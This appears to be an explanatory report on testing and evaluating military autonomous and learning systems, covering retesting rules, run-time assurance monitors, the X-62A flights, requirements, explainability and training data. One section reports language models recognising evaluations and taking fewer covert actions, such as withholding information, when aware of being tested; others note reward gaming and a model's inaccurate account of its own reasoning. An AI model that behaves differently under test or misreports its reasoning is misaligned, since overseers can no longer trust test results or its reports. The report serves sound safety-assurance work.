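The Department of Defense's 2015 working group borrowed a distinction from the National Research Council between non-deterministic systems, which can respond differently in conditions that look identical, and adaptive systems, which respond differently over time because they learn from experience. A system can be one without being the other. Suppose the supply truck is non-deterministic but not adaptive, and stops in time for a pedestrian nine times in ten. Old test results remain valid because the truck has not changed, but one success is weak evidence about the next attempt, so testers have to repeat each scenario and estimate how often the truck succeeds.

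If the truck learns in service (dynamic learning), old test results describe an earlier version of it, and possibly nobody knows when it changed or by how much.

With a software update, testers at least know the date of the change and can keep both versions. The old test results remain accurate for the old version, but their relevance to the new one depends on what the developer changed. Correcting a place name on a map probably would not affect braking, but retraining the vision network could affect every decision the truck makes.

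A new mission doesn't change a system's software, so earlier test results are still true, but they may not cover the new conditions. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives the example of a ground vehicle built for fully marked American roads that the army then needs in the United Kingdom, where traffic drives on the left. Testers could probably reuse their measurements of braking distance but would have to test lane-keeping and junctions again. The department warns that commanders may use a system on a mission it cannot handle, or leave it behind when it would have worked.

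Non-determinism also makes the other changes harder to detect. After an update, testers normally run regression tests, repeating earlier tests to check that nothing has got worse. If the truck passes a scenario 90 per cent of the time both before and after an update, there is still a 9 per cent chance that it will pass with the old version and fail with the new one. A set of 1,000 such scenarios would produce about 90 apparent regressions even though nothing had got worse. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall in the pass rate from 90 to 80 per cent in a single scenario, testers would need about 200 runs of each version.

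### Why a test of a learning system is a snapshot

A neural network makes its decisions using a large set of numbers, called parameters, which developers normally fix before release. With dynamic learning, the parameters keep changing as the truck gains experience, so a test result applies only to the truck as it was that day. Trucks that start out identical will also become different if one works in a desert and another in a forest, so testing one no longer shows how the others will behave. Testing can itself affect the results, because a truck that meets the same obstacle ten times on a range may learn that obstacle. To prevent this, testers would have to restore a saved copy of the software before each run.

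The Department of Defense gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and adapts by avoiding brown surfaces. The change may be barely noticeable, and testers would see nothing wrong if they checked the vehicle only on tarmac or green grass. They would have to decide whether the change was appropriate and how it affected the vehicle on other brown terrain, such as dirt roads.

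This could be the beginning of drift, in which performance gradually moves away from what the mission needs. Drift is hard to detect with small samples. Suppose the truck fails to detect 1 per cent of pedestrians at first and 4 per cent six months later. Testers who then check it against 40 pedestrians have about a one in five chance of seeing no failures.

Catastrophic forgetting is more drastic. A network stores everything it has learned in the same parameters, so adjusting them to fit new experience can overwrite what it learned earlier, and eventually nearly all of its original training. The Department of Defense considers this a particular problem when everyday use does not include rare but important situations. A truck that spends a year on empty desert roads might become very good at driving through sand but lose its ability to recognise a child, and its daily record would show no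 problem until it entered a town.

The department describes the challenges of dynamic learning as "not yet widespread", without giving figures. It also calls dynamic learning "recursive self-improvement", a phrase that suggests much more than a truck learning to avoid brown ground. Developers can avoid most of the problem by freezing the parameters before release, collecting data from the field, retraining the software at base and sending out the result as an update, but the system then adapts more slowly. According to the department, systems that learn could have significant advantages against an enemy who is also adapting, and failing to use dynamic learning where it would help is itself a risk.

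### What the directive's retesting rules would cost

Directive 3000.09 contains rules for testing a weapon again after it changes, which the Department of Defense reproduces in its guidebook. They apply after initial operational testing, and the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation decides how to apply several of them:

- any further change needs verification and testing to ensure that critical safety features have not degraded;
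- testers must use the best available methods, automated where feasible, and look for new operating states;
- each new or revised operating state needs additional tests of its own;
- a change to the state transition matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system;
- the armed service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more testing.

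An operating state is a mode such as driving, waiting for an operator or reversing. The state transition matrix is a table showing which states can follow each state. An update that allowed the truck to go from waiting to reversing without an operator's permission would change the matrix.

The truck is unarmed, but the department recommends the same principles for it, so it can serve as a rough example of how long testing under these rules would take. Suppose the developer issues an update every week, and testers put each one through the 2,995 simulated runs of the zero-failure test, at ten minutes a run. With 20 simulators, testing each update would take about 25 hours, which is manageable.

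Live testing is harder to fit in. If ten of the year's 52 updates revise an operating state and each needs 80 live runs, they occupy the range for 100 working days at eight runs a day. If two more updates change the matrix and each requires a 30-day operational test, testing one type of truck takes 160 of the year's roughly 250 working days. An 80-run trial also takes two weeks, so by the time testers finish it, the developer has issued two more versions. Monthly releases would give them time to catch up, but a fix for a dangerous fault might then have to wait.

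Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If every version of the truck fails on average once in 10,000 runs, ten times better than required, each version still has a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 2,995 runs. About 13 good updates a year would fail the test, and engineers would have to investigate each one. The longer plan that allows one failure would reject only about four, but would need nearly 60 per cent more runs.

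These rules suit changes that people make deliberately. A truck that adjusts its parameters after every journey would change several hundred times a year, and read literally, the directive would require tests after each adjustment. The word "appropriate" in the directive gives officials room to avoid this, but the directive does not explain how. Retraining a vision network also does not necessarily add an operating state or alter the matrix. The general duty to check safety features would still apply, but the more specific triggers for further testing might not.

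The same standard appears in a political declaration on military AI. By the time the Department of Defense published its guidebook, 58 countries had endorsed the declaration, but Russia and China had not. Under the declaration, governments should ensure that critical safety features have not degraded in systems that learn or update continuously, for example by monitoring them.

### How run-time assurance works

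Run-time assurance could greatly reduce retesting, because the monitor and its backup stay the same when the monitored software changes. The Department of Defense's 2015 working group called this software the "untrusted component", meaning nobody has certified it to the level its function requires.

As the truck approaches an obstacle, the designers first define a safe set, which contains every state in which the truck has not hit the obstacle. A monitor needs a smaller set, containing only the states from which a backup controller could still stop in time, because at the edge of the safe set it is too late to brake.

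The backup in this case simply brakes at a constant rate. If *d* is the distance to the obstacle, *v* the speed, *τ* the delay before the brakes take hold and *a* the deceleration, the monitor should switch to the backup when:

*d* ≤ *vτ* + *v*²/2*a*

The first term is the distance covered during the delay, and the second is the braking distance. At 15 metres per second (54 km/h), with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, they are 4.5 and 22.5 metres, or 27 metres in total. The monitor therefore leaves the driving software in control at 28 metres and takes over at 27.

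The backup may work only under certain conditions. For example, hard braking in the middle of a sharp turn could tip the truck over. The Department of Defense's working group therefore included a transition component, which brings the machine from whatever state the untrusted software left it in to one the backup can handle.

The switching condition does not depend on how the driving software reaches its decisions. The evidence for the monitor and backup therefore remains valid even if the developer updates that software every week or it retrains itself every night, as long as the brakes, sensors and load stay within the limits that engineers assumed. No other method in the guidebook deals so directly with changing software. But the monitor guards against only the failures its designers specified. If the driving software got much worse, the truck might never hit anything and still fail to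 deliver its cargo.

Some designs intervene more gradually. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a filter that repeatedly calculates the path an aircraft would follow under its backup controller. If necessary, the filter adjusts the desired command so that this path always leads to a region of safe states without breaking a limit on the way. The filter is mathematically guaranteed to keep an aircraft safe if the aircraft moves as the filter's equations describe. The researchers also tested it in simulation on a more realistic aircraft model, which was based on flight-test data and controlled by a neural network.

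### Where run-time assurance fails

The switching condition depends on accurate numbers. Suppose the road is wet and the truck can decelerate at only 3 metres per second squared. A monitor still set for 5 will take over at 27 metres, and the truck will hit the obstacle at about 34 km/h. Designers could guard against late switching by assuming a wet road at all times and switching at 42 metres, but the monitor would then often interrupt a truck that had plenty of room to stop.

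Some dangerous states, such as mistaking an ambulance for a military truck, are also very difficult to express as a limit. Haugh and colleagues point out that a monitor would need to catch bad decisions and misreadings of the surroundings as well as dangerous movements. To catch the ambulance error, it would need its own reliable way of recognising ambulances, and engineers who had one would probably have put it in the main software already. The Department of Defense also considers it a significant challenge to define a safety boundary with many dimensions and check it in real time.

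IDA objects that the fail-safe system also needs verification and validation, and that an enemy may try to trigger it deliberately. Using several monitors on one machine also creates new interactions, though Haugh and colleagues stop short of saying so. One monitor may order an aircraft to climb to avoid a collision while another orders it to descend below a forbidden zone. Ten monitors make 45 pairs that could conflict, and testers would also have to check what happens when each monitor returns control to the main software. If that software learns in service, it might come to rely on the monitor, for example by driving faster because the monitor has always braked in time.

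This limits how many undesirable behaviours engineers can sensibly guard against with monitors, but the method is still useful because a few simple monitors are much easier to test than a neural network. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for a planned flight of two aircraft in formation, includes the monitor among the things that could go wrong. The planners evidently did not want to rely on the monitor alone, so the plan also calls for preplanned scenarios, simulation before every flight and enough space between the aircraft for a human safety pilot to recover.

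### Flights with changing software on the X-62A

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk military research, has used machine-learning software to fly a modified two-seat F-16 called the X-62A VISTA. The aircraft can imitate the handling of other aircraft and run experimental software. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the first flights under its Air Combat Evolution programme took place in early December 2022, less than three years after similar software was flying only simulated F-16s.

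The team made 21 test flights by September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to the Air Force report *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). DefenseScoop (2024) gave the same totals but took them from a Defense Department announcement on the same day, so it does not independently confirm them. The flights fell into three periods, with engineers reprogramming the software almost daily, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

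The team began with defensive manoeuvres before trying attacks. In the final stage, the X-62A flew mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board the X-62A could disconnect the AI independently, but Kohler reports that they never had to during the dogfights.

That is an impressive safety record for software that changed by nearly 5,000 lines per flight on average. It is weak evidence about the reliability of any one version, because results from 21 flights with different software cannot be combined into a single failure rate. The programme shows that a team can change learned software very quickly and fly it safely when a trained human on board acts as the monitor, a safeguard that an uncrewed aircraft would lack.

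A later experiment on the same aircraft reversed the roles. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes a week of flights in which a human pilot gave pitch and roll commands, and run-time assurance software smoothly blended them with a backup controller's. The software completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot tried to break the safety limits. This is good evidence that such software works on a real fighter and not only in simulation. But a neural network may make mistakes that no pilot would think of trying, and 14 test points are too few to estimate how often the software would fail.

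In April 2026, an AI agent steered the X-62A towards another aircraft using live data from an infrared sensor. It made 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026). Even if all 27 had succeeded and had been random trials of one software version, they would show only that this version fails less than about 11 per cent of the time. The campaign's main contribution to testing may be its pace. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports that recent tests combined outside companies' software, extra hardware and safety constraints within three months.

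Lockheed Martin has also used the aircraft to test software that evades missiles. The aircraft flew more than a hundred test points after a simulation campaign, and the software's behaviour carried over consistently from simulation to flight, according to Army Recognition. The result deserves some caution because Lockheed Martin was testing its own product.

The X-62A is one of a kind, so results obtained on it may not hold on other aircraft. The Air Force may soon be better able to find out whether they do. In July 2026, DARPA (2026) announced that an AI agent was flying an F-16 in Florida, one of a group that the Air Force has converted for autonomous flight.

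### Predicting what a system will become

Retesting and monitoring deal with changes that have already happened, but a programme manager also wants to know whether next year's version will be good enough. The performance growth curve, which reliability engineers already use for ordinary equipment, is one method the Department of Defense recommends for this. Testers count relevant events, such as major failures, losses of control or incorrect decisions, then fit a curve to the trend and extend it.

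A common model is *N* = *λt*^*β*, where *N* is the total number of failures after *t* hours of testing, and testers estimate *λ* and *β* from the data. If *β* is below 1, failures are becoming less frequent. Suppose the truck has 20 failures in its first 100 hours and 40 by hour 400. The total doubled while the hours quadrupled, so *β* is 0.5 and *λ* is 2. The failure rate after *t* hours is *λβt*^(*β*−1), or 1/√*t* here, which means one failure every 20 hours at hour 400. If the trend continues, the rate will fall to one failure every 50 hours by hour 2,500.

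The forecast depends on developers finding and fixing faults at a similar pace, and on the truck working in similar conditions. The department warns that most of these models do not account for changes in the environment, and that simple ones may not suit complex systems. They are therefore more useful when a developer updates the truck than when its mission changes. Their forecasts could also be misleading for a truck that learns, because its overall failure rate might fall steadily on desert roads while it was losing the ability to recognise children. Separate curves for rare situations would help, but testers would have to stage those situations regularly to get any data.

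Traditional testers judge a system as it is today. For systems that learn after fielding, Haugh and colleagues wanted models that predict the system "as it might become". Such a model would need to represent how the software learns and what it is likely to encounter.

Testers could build it by simulating many possible futures. They could give each of 200 copies of the truck's software a different year of simulated journeys and run the zero-failure test on every copy once a quarter. That would take about 2.4 million test runs, or 17 days on 1,000 simulators at ten minutes a run, not counting the simulated journeys. The result would be a range of trucks that the original might become, some of them perhaps unsafe. However, the forecast would be only as good as the simulated journeys, and an enemy who knew that the truck was learning could try to give it experiences that nobody had simulated.

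Research for the Pentagon's operational test office has not yet produced the predictions that IDA wanted. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) describes work under a heading about weapons "built to change over time". The researchers set out to build a digital twin, a computer model that exchanges data with a real system so that data from each can guide changes to the other. They modelled a hypersonic glide missile and studied how uncertainty about its mass and aerodynamics affected its range and final speed. But their model had no live connection to a missile, and they had no flight-test data to compare it with. It reproduced the results of an earlier published model, which is a reasonable check on the programming. The missile does not learn, so the work is at most a first step towards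 those predictions.

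## Untestable requirements, opaque components and training data

Testing can fail even when a system never changes. Testers cannot call a decision wrong if nobody has properly stated what the system should do, and engineers cannot correct a wrong decision if nobody can find out what caused it. In systems that use machine learning, both the standard and the cause depend partly on the training data.

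### The robot arm and the tool

The Department of Defense gives the example of a robot arm that must pick up a tool and avoid everything else in its workspace. Engineers might begin with two rules, that the arm shall not contact objects and that it shall grasp the tool, but these conflict because the tool is an object. They could instead list the objects the arm must avoid, but the list would not cover an unexpected object, such as a mug that somebody puts down. If they keep adding rules, they eventually produce a script that leaves the autonomy's designer nothing to decide.

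The opposite mistake is to delete every behaviour that looks untestable, which might leave only the requirement to "retrieve the tool safely". A tester could not then fail an arm for brushing against a cable, because nobody had said whether that mattered.

The department partly blames engineers who write requirements without knowing much about autonomy. Better training would help, but engineers still cannot foresee every scene in which the arm will work, and the right action depends on the scene. It is sensible for the arm to push aside a rag, for example, but dangerous for it to do the same with a live cable. Documents written for human operators leave out such distinctions because their writers can rely on people to infer them.

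The department advises engineers to specify what the system should achieve and to leave the method open unless it matters. It also advises them to state which decisions the machine should make, record the operating conditions they have assumed and check the requirements for conflicts. A requirement for the arm might be: "With up to ten loose objects on the bench, the arm shall lift the tool within 20 seconds in at least 95 per cent of trials, without pressing on anything else with more than two newtons of force." Testers could support that claim with 59 random trials without a failure, using the same formula as for the truck.

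Much of the difficulty now lies in defining "loose objects". Somebody has to decide whether the term includes glass, cables and human hands, and how to arrange the objects on the bench. The department also wants requirements to be measurable yet flexible enough to cover failures that nobody has documented, and these aims conflict.

If the arm learns by trial and error, engineers must also translate the requirement into a reward function, the score that the software is trained to maximise. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, warn that such functions are hard to write by hand and that a machine may earn a high score in a way its designer did not intend. Suppose an arm gains one point for lifting the tool and loses one for each other object it touches. Early in training, it might touch two other objects while lifting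 the tool on each attempt. It would then score minus one each time, but could score zero by never moving. A tester who reads only the written requirement would not foresee this problem.

### Judging a decision by its elements

Participants in the August 2015 workshop broke a decision down into the usual elements of decision theory: actions, states, outcomes, utility, resources, and information and its cost. These give testers something more specific to examine than whether a machine "decided well". The table applies them to the supply truck as it approaches a bridge that may be damaged.

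| Element | At the bridge | What a tester would have to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Cross, take a detour or send a small drone to inspect | Whether the software considers every option the truck really has |
| States | The bridge is sound or damaged | How closely the truck's estimated probabilities match real frequencies |
| Outcomes | Arrival on time, arrival late or loss of the truck | Whether the predicted results of each action are accurate |
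| Utility | How much delay is worth risking to save the truck | Whether the software's priorities match the commander's |
| Resources | Fuel, battery charge and computing time | Whether the software keeps within its budgets |
| Information and its cost | Five minutes for the drone's inspection | Whether the software gathers information when it is worth the delay |

The calculation at the bridge is short. The detour takes 20 extra minutes, and the commander considers the loss of the truck as bad as a delay of 1,000 minutes. Let *p* be the probability that the bridge is damaged, and assume that a damaged bridge always collapses and that the drone's inspection is always right. The expected costs, in minutes, are:

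- crossing at once: 1,000*p*;
- taking the detour: 20;
- inspecting first: 5 + 20*p*, because the truck then needs the detour only if the bridge is damaged.

Inspecting has the lowest average loss when *p* is between about 0.5 and 75 per cent. At 10 per cent, the average loss is 7 minutes for inspecting, 20 for the detour and 100 for crossing at once. A truck that crossed anyway would get over safely nine times in ten, so a tester who looked only at arrivals would usually record a bad decision as a success.

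The right answer also depends on the commander's priorities. If *p* is 5 per cent, the truck should inspect the bridge, with an expected penalty of 6 minutes. But if the commander considers losing the truck only as bad as a 100-minute delay, the expected penalty for crossing at once is 5 minutes, so crossing becomes the best choice. Measuring the truck can't settle how bad its loss would be, so the people who write the requirement have to supply that figure. Commanders rarely express such trade-offs in minutes, and some would object to doing so where lives are at stake. But if nobody states the trade-off, the developer will build their own choice into the software by default.

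### Requirements about what must never happen

Many of the most important requirements are negative, such as that the arm must not hit a person or that the truck must not enter a minefield. Trials can't prove that the arm will never hit anybody, however many are run, whereas one success is enough to show that it can lift a tool. Testers can only estimate an upper limit on how often the arm might hit someone, as with the truck's failure rate.

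Some negative requirements are easier to verify. Haugh and colleagues give the example of a weapon that cannot fire while its turret is rotating. Firing and rotation both happen inside the machine, so engineers may be able to formally prove that the weapon meets this requirement. "Do not hit a person" is harder because it depends on recognising a person, for which no comparable definition exists.

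A requirement that forbids an action also needs to be paired with one that the system perform its task. A robotic arm could satisfy every prohibition by never moving, and a truck could avoid running anyone over by stopping for every shadow. Testers therefore have to measure both forbidden actions and failures to perform the task, and report them together, so that a developer cannot improve one figure by making the other worse unnoticed.

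### Locating the fault

When an autonomous truck fails to stop for a pedestrian, the fault may lie in perception (it did not detect a person), reasoning (it predicted that she would move out of the way) or selection (it identified the danger but selected driving on anyway). At each stage, the cause may be a coding error, an unsuitable algorithm or poor training data. That makes nine possible explanations, not counting a broken sensor, and someone watching the truck could not tell which was correct.

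Sparrow and colleagues distinguish between problems that developers can fix, problems they can only exchange for others, and problems they must put up with. Their example is Doppler radar, which detects movement. If it misses a fast vehicle, something is broken, because fast targets stand out clearly from the ground. With slow targets, wind can cause false alarms. A higher detection threshold would remove some of these alarms but would also make the radar miss some vehicles. A stationary target may look exactly like its background to the radar, and no adjustment will help.

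Such an exchange probably explains why some Tesla cars on Autopilot ran into stationary fire engines. Sparrow and colleagues explain that the software ignored radar returns from stationary objects because they caused too many false alarms, and left such obstacles to the driver. Because this behavior was intended, an engineer searching the code would not have found a bug.

To separate bad perception from bad reasoning, testers need to see the machine's world model, the information about its surroundings and itself that its decision software uses. They record the sensor data, watch how the world model changes and compare the model with what was really there. This is hard because the model may be a set of numbers in no form a person would recognise.

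A world model can also be accurate and still inadequate. Sparrow and colleagues describe a vehicle that brakes badly on ice because it measures wheel grip but has no record of temperature or recent weather. A model can also contain the wrong kind of detail. For braking, knowing that it rained this week is less useful than knowing that it has been raining for half an hour. Haugh and colleagues conclude more generally that a good model must contain the right information for the mission, and that high resolution and close resemblance to reality are not enough. Developers may have to experiment to learn what information the mission requires.

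If the world model is correct and complete but the machine still acts against its mission's priorities, the fault is in action selection. A truck that crosses the bridge because it wrongly estimates the risk of damage at 0.1 per cent has a different fault from one that correctly estimates 10 per cent but gives almost no weight to its own loss. Both trucks cross, so testers can distinguish the two faults only by examining the internal figures.

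The fatal Uber crash shows that a failure can have several causes. In 2018, Sparrow and colleagues suggested several possibilities, including a misidentified pedestrian, a wrong prediction of her path and a deliberate decision to leave the response to the driver. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, published its conclusions in November 2019, and several of these suggestions were partly right. The system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the system discarded her earlier track, which spoiled its prediction of her path. When it recognised an emergency, it waited a second before responding, as designed, to avoid braking for false alarms. The safety driver was looking at her phone. Investigators could reconstruct this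 sequence because the car had recorded its own classifications and predictions.

### Linking behaviour to mission results

Even when each decision can be explained, it may be unclear which ones determined the mission's outcome. Haugh and colleagues compare this to working out which players, and which of their habits, make a football team win. Incomplete requirements make the problem worse, particularly when they simply describe how a human would do the job.

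For example, a developer makes the truck more sensitive to pedestrians, and late deliveries rise from 10 to 40 per cent on a route through a crowded town. If both versions would be late about 11 per cent of the time on the bypass, it would be better to change the route planner than to make the new detector less cautious. Testers can check this by trying both detectors on both routes. With many more behaviours to vary, they again have to choose a sample of the combinations. Internal records can reduce the work by showing how many minutes the truck lost at each stop and what it was waiting for.

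### Instruments for machine reasoning

Haugh and colleagues compare cognitive instrumentation, or measurement inside the decision software, to the temperature and voltage readings engineers take when testing hardware. For the truck, this instrumentation might record each object the software detects, correctly or not, and its predicted path, as well as the actions the planner evaluates and their scores.

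Recording everything is not feasible. A vision network that produces ten million internal values per image, at 30 images a second and four bytes a value, generates 1.2 gigabytes a second. A ten-minute run would produce 720 gigabytes, and 2,995 such runs would produce more than two million gigabytes. The truck also has limited space and power for recording equipment. Haugh and colleagues wanted researchers to identify the smallest set of measurements that would still support an explanation, because people cannot understand a complete description.

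The Department of Defense recommends that developers build such instruments into the system, which is easier if the contract requires an open architecture with connections for them. It also proposes a test user interface that lets testers read the recorded data and manipulate the system's internal state, inputs and outputs. For instance, they could reset the truck to its state just before it failed, alter a sensor reading, inject a software fault or override a control algorithm.

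This would let testers locate a fault by substitution. They would reset the truck to the moment before it failed to stop, replace its world model with a correct one and run the planner again. If the truck now stops, the error came from perception or from a prediction stored in the model. If it still drives on, they correct the planner's estimate of the risk. If that makes no difference, they look at how the planner chooses between actions. The department cautions that such artificial inputs may not capture the complexity of real conditions, so testers would still need to repeat the scenario on a road.

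The method also requires that testers be able to separate the system's stages. Ellis and colleagues distinguish modular designs, which have separate perception and planning components, from end-to-end designs, in which a single network turns sensor data directly into commands. An end-to-end network has no explicit world model for testers to replace.

PilotNet, an experimental network from the chip company NVIDIA, is an example of such a design. It learned to steer from camera images paired with the steering of human drivers, without labels identifying lane markings. Bojarski and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, traced which parts of an image most affected its steering. These were mainly lane markings, road edges and other cars. To check this, they shifted only those parts of the image sideways, and the steering changed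 almost as much as when they shifted the whole image. Shifting only the background had much less effect.

The check matters because it tests the explanation by changing the input, whereas a highlighted picture alone can mislead. The Department of Defense describes a hypothetical network that appears to recognise stop signs but actually responds to a certain shade of red. A picture showing what influenced the network might highlight the sign, just as it would for a network that had learned the shape and lettering. To tell the two apart, testers would have to show the network a red barn door or a stop sign with the colour removed. Even the PilotNet result shows only what the network used in the images tried, not how well it would steer in snow.

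### What became of explainable AI

In 2018, Haugh and colleagues at IDA expected a good deal from Explainable Artificial Intelligence, a programme DARPA had recently begun. They listed four uses for explanations: diagnosing faults, predicting behaviour, setting the limits of dependable use and helping people to trust a machine appropriately. They expected each use to need its own kind of explanation. They also warned that a machine's reports on its own reasoning would need checking against its internal states.

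Progress on tools for testers has been slow. In its 2025 guidebook, the department recommends cognitive instrumentation for ten of the fifteen challenges it lists, but says in the same entry that resources for it are lacking. It refers readers to a 2019 survey of explainable AI and accepts that instrumentation may not make some AI components understandable.

Research on language models supports the warning about self-reports. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how a commercial model added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the total while another worked out the last digit. But when the researchers asked the model for its method, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school. That explanation would have satisfied an operator, but it did not describe what the model had done. The researchers reported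 that their technique gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so a tester could not yet count on it to explain any particular failure.

When no explanation is available, testers can treat the component as a black box and study only its inputs and outputs. Ellis and colleagues think this approach is often better for whole systems, while methods that look inside are better for components. The two work well together, since testers can measure how often a machine fails from its outputs and may learn why from its internal records.

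### Checking the training data

A neural network may learn the wrong thing from its training examples even when its code is correct. Haugh and colleagues cite image software that was supposed to distinguish American from Russian military equipment but had learned to distinguish bright pictures from dark ones. Ellis and colleagues describe how a software agent could similarly appear to have learned to reach a goal square when it had learned to reach a green one, because the goal was always green.

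Ordinary accuracy tests can miss such faults. Developers usually set aside some of their examples for testing, and if the goal is green in all of them, an agent that seeks green will score 100 per cent. Testers would be more likely to catch the problem if they set aside whole locations, seasons or cameras, so that the test examples came from different conditions. They could also break the pairing by photographing Russian tanks in bright sunshine.

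Labels, which tell the network what each example shows, also need checking. If 2 per cent of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect classifier scores only 98 per cent. On a yes-or-no task, a classifier that is wrong 1 per cent of the time would appear to be wrong about 3 per cent of the time, so testers could not confirm that it met a requirement of 99 per cent accuracy. An independent expert could recheck a random sample of the labels. If all 299 labels in a sample are correct, testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the labels in the full set are wrong. The department points out that labelling military data requires specialists, who may be in short supply, and that some complex situations have no established right answer to use as a label.

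Rare objects cause a further problem. If a developer has 10,000 pictures of ordinary vehicles but only 20 of military ambulances, a common remedy is to copy the 20 until the numbers balance. The network still trains on only 20 different ambulance pictures and may learn their peculiarities, such as a particular tree in the background. If the developer divides the data into training and test sets after copying, the same pictures will appear in both, and the test will mostly measure memorisation. Sparrow and colleagues therefore consider cross-validation, in which developers repeatedly train on part of the data and test on the rest, of limited value for rare events. Even if the network classified 20 new pictures correctly, this would show only that it misses fewer than about 14 per cent of similar ambulances.

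Data are scarcest on enemies, who conceal their plans and, as the department notes, mislead observers. Developers can generate artificial examples, but somebody then has to judge whether they are credible, with very little real data to compare them against. Probably the best testers can do is record which kinds of enemy equipment and behaviour the data include, and tell commanders that performance against anything else is unknown.

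### Systems that recognise a test

None of the lists compared here has an entry for systems that behave differently when they recognise a test. The closest is probably the guidebook's entry on black box components, but that concerns unknown behaviour in untested situations. A system that recognised tests could fail in service in the same scenario it had passed on the range.

This would not require any intention to deceive. A truck trained and tested on the same range might learn to slow down near the orange markers that staff put beside every dummy pedestrian. It would then pass every test but hit real pedestrians, because they have no markers beside them.

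Language models can recognise tests more generally. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models transcripts of both tests and real use and asked which were which. Given a random transcript of each kind, the best model would rank the test as the likelier test 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing. Recognising a test also seems to affect how models behave. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that models took fewer covert actions, such as withholding information from users, when they were more aware of being evaluated.

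These experiments involved language models working with text, so they provide little evidence about a truck whose vision network has no concept of a test. They are more relevant to a vehicle that uses a language model to plan or interpret orders. Testers could look for the effect by running each scenario in two versions, one with the usual signs of a test and one with as many as possible removed. As in regression testing, they would need many runs of each version to detect a modest fall in the pass rate. They would also have to guess which signs the system was using, and might remove the wrong ones.

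## Human-machine teaming, safety and hostile interference

Certifiers have long relied on operators to catch a machine's errors, and autonomy weakens or removes that check. The check was never perfect, and accidents still kill several people a year and cost millions of dollars in lost equipment even with highly trained operators, according to the Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook. But testers could leave some tasks to the operator, such as noticing that a sensor reading makes no sense. With autonomous systems, testers have to determine whether the machine can do these tasks itself.

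### How people will use the system

Armed forces have traditionally designed a weapon around a reasonable guess at how crews would use it, and worked out the concept of operations, tactics and training much later. Haugh and colleagues argue that this order no longer works when a machine operates itself and interacts with people on its own, because how it does so is part of its design. Testers therefore have to examine the concept of operations together with the machine, and much earlier than usual.

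For example, the supply truck might call a remote operator twice an hour, for four minutes each time. With one truck per operator, help is immediate. If the army later gives each operator five trucks, a truck that stops for help will have to wait at the roadside about half the time, perhaps under fire, because the other four take up about 32 minutes of the operator's time every hour. The one-truck trials don't show whether this arrangement works, even though the software is the same. Training is part of the design for a similar reason. If an amber light means that the software has low confidence in the truck's route, a trial measures both the light and how well operators have learned what it means.

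The Department of Defense advises testers to adapt their tests to the operator's role. If a person must approve each action, testers mainly check whether the display supports an informed decision. If a person only supervises, testers check whether the machine raises an alert when something is wrong and whether the supervisor responds in time. If nobody can intervene, they check whether the machine follows its commander's intent.

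The department also recommends measuring situational awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and predicting what will happen next. Testers could pause a simulation and ask the operator where a truck is and what it is about to do. If they measure only reaction times, they may not notice when an operator responds quickly to a situation they have misunderstood.

### Measuring trust

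An operator's trust in a machine is a set of attitudes that affect how they use it, and asking only how much they trust it will not capture them. Tate (2021), in *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, calls a system trustworthy to the extent that it dependably does its job, dependably avoids undesirable actions, and can depend on its human partners to use it correctly. A self-driving car that suddenly needs its driver to act decisively after hours of boredom fails the last condition, even if its software works as designed. Because operators' attitudes change with experience and with events outside the team, design and testing are not enough to produce the right ones, and Tate rejects the popular idea that developers can "build in" trust.

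Operators who trust a machine too little ignore it or switch it off, so the armed forces lose its benefits. When operators trust it too much, they miss its errors. Testers can use surveys to record what operators think of a machine, but they also need to check whether operators rely on it when it is right and not when it is wrong.

Suppose a simulator offers two operators the same 200 routes, 20 of them bad. The first accepts every route, while the second rejects 15 of the bad routes but also 45 good ones. The first makes more correct decisions, 180 to 150. However, the second is the better choice if taking a bad route does more than three times as much harm as refusing a good one, as it probably would if the bad routes were mined.

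Operators may also behave differently because they know they are in a test, which is called the laboratory effect. Tate describes software for reading medical images that helped doctors find cancers in controlled experiments. In ordinary practice, it raised costs without improving detection, and some patients did worse. Researchers have attributed this difference to the laboratory effect. An operator who is being observed on a test range is likely to be more attentive than the same person on a quiet night six months later.

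### Whether teaming is harder to assure than full autonomy

In his 2019 briefing for IDA, Tate claimed that real-time teaming with people requires more sophisticated assurance cases than full autonomy. He labelled this an assertion and supported it with reasons but no measurements. One reason is that teaming adds human factors to the state space. If testers describe the operator by five factors, such as fatigue and workload, at three levels each, they multiply the number of combinations by 243.

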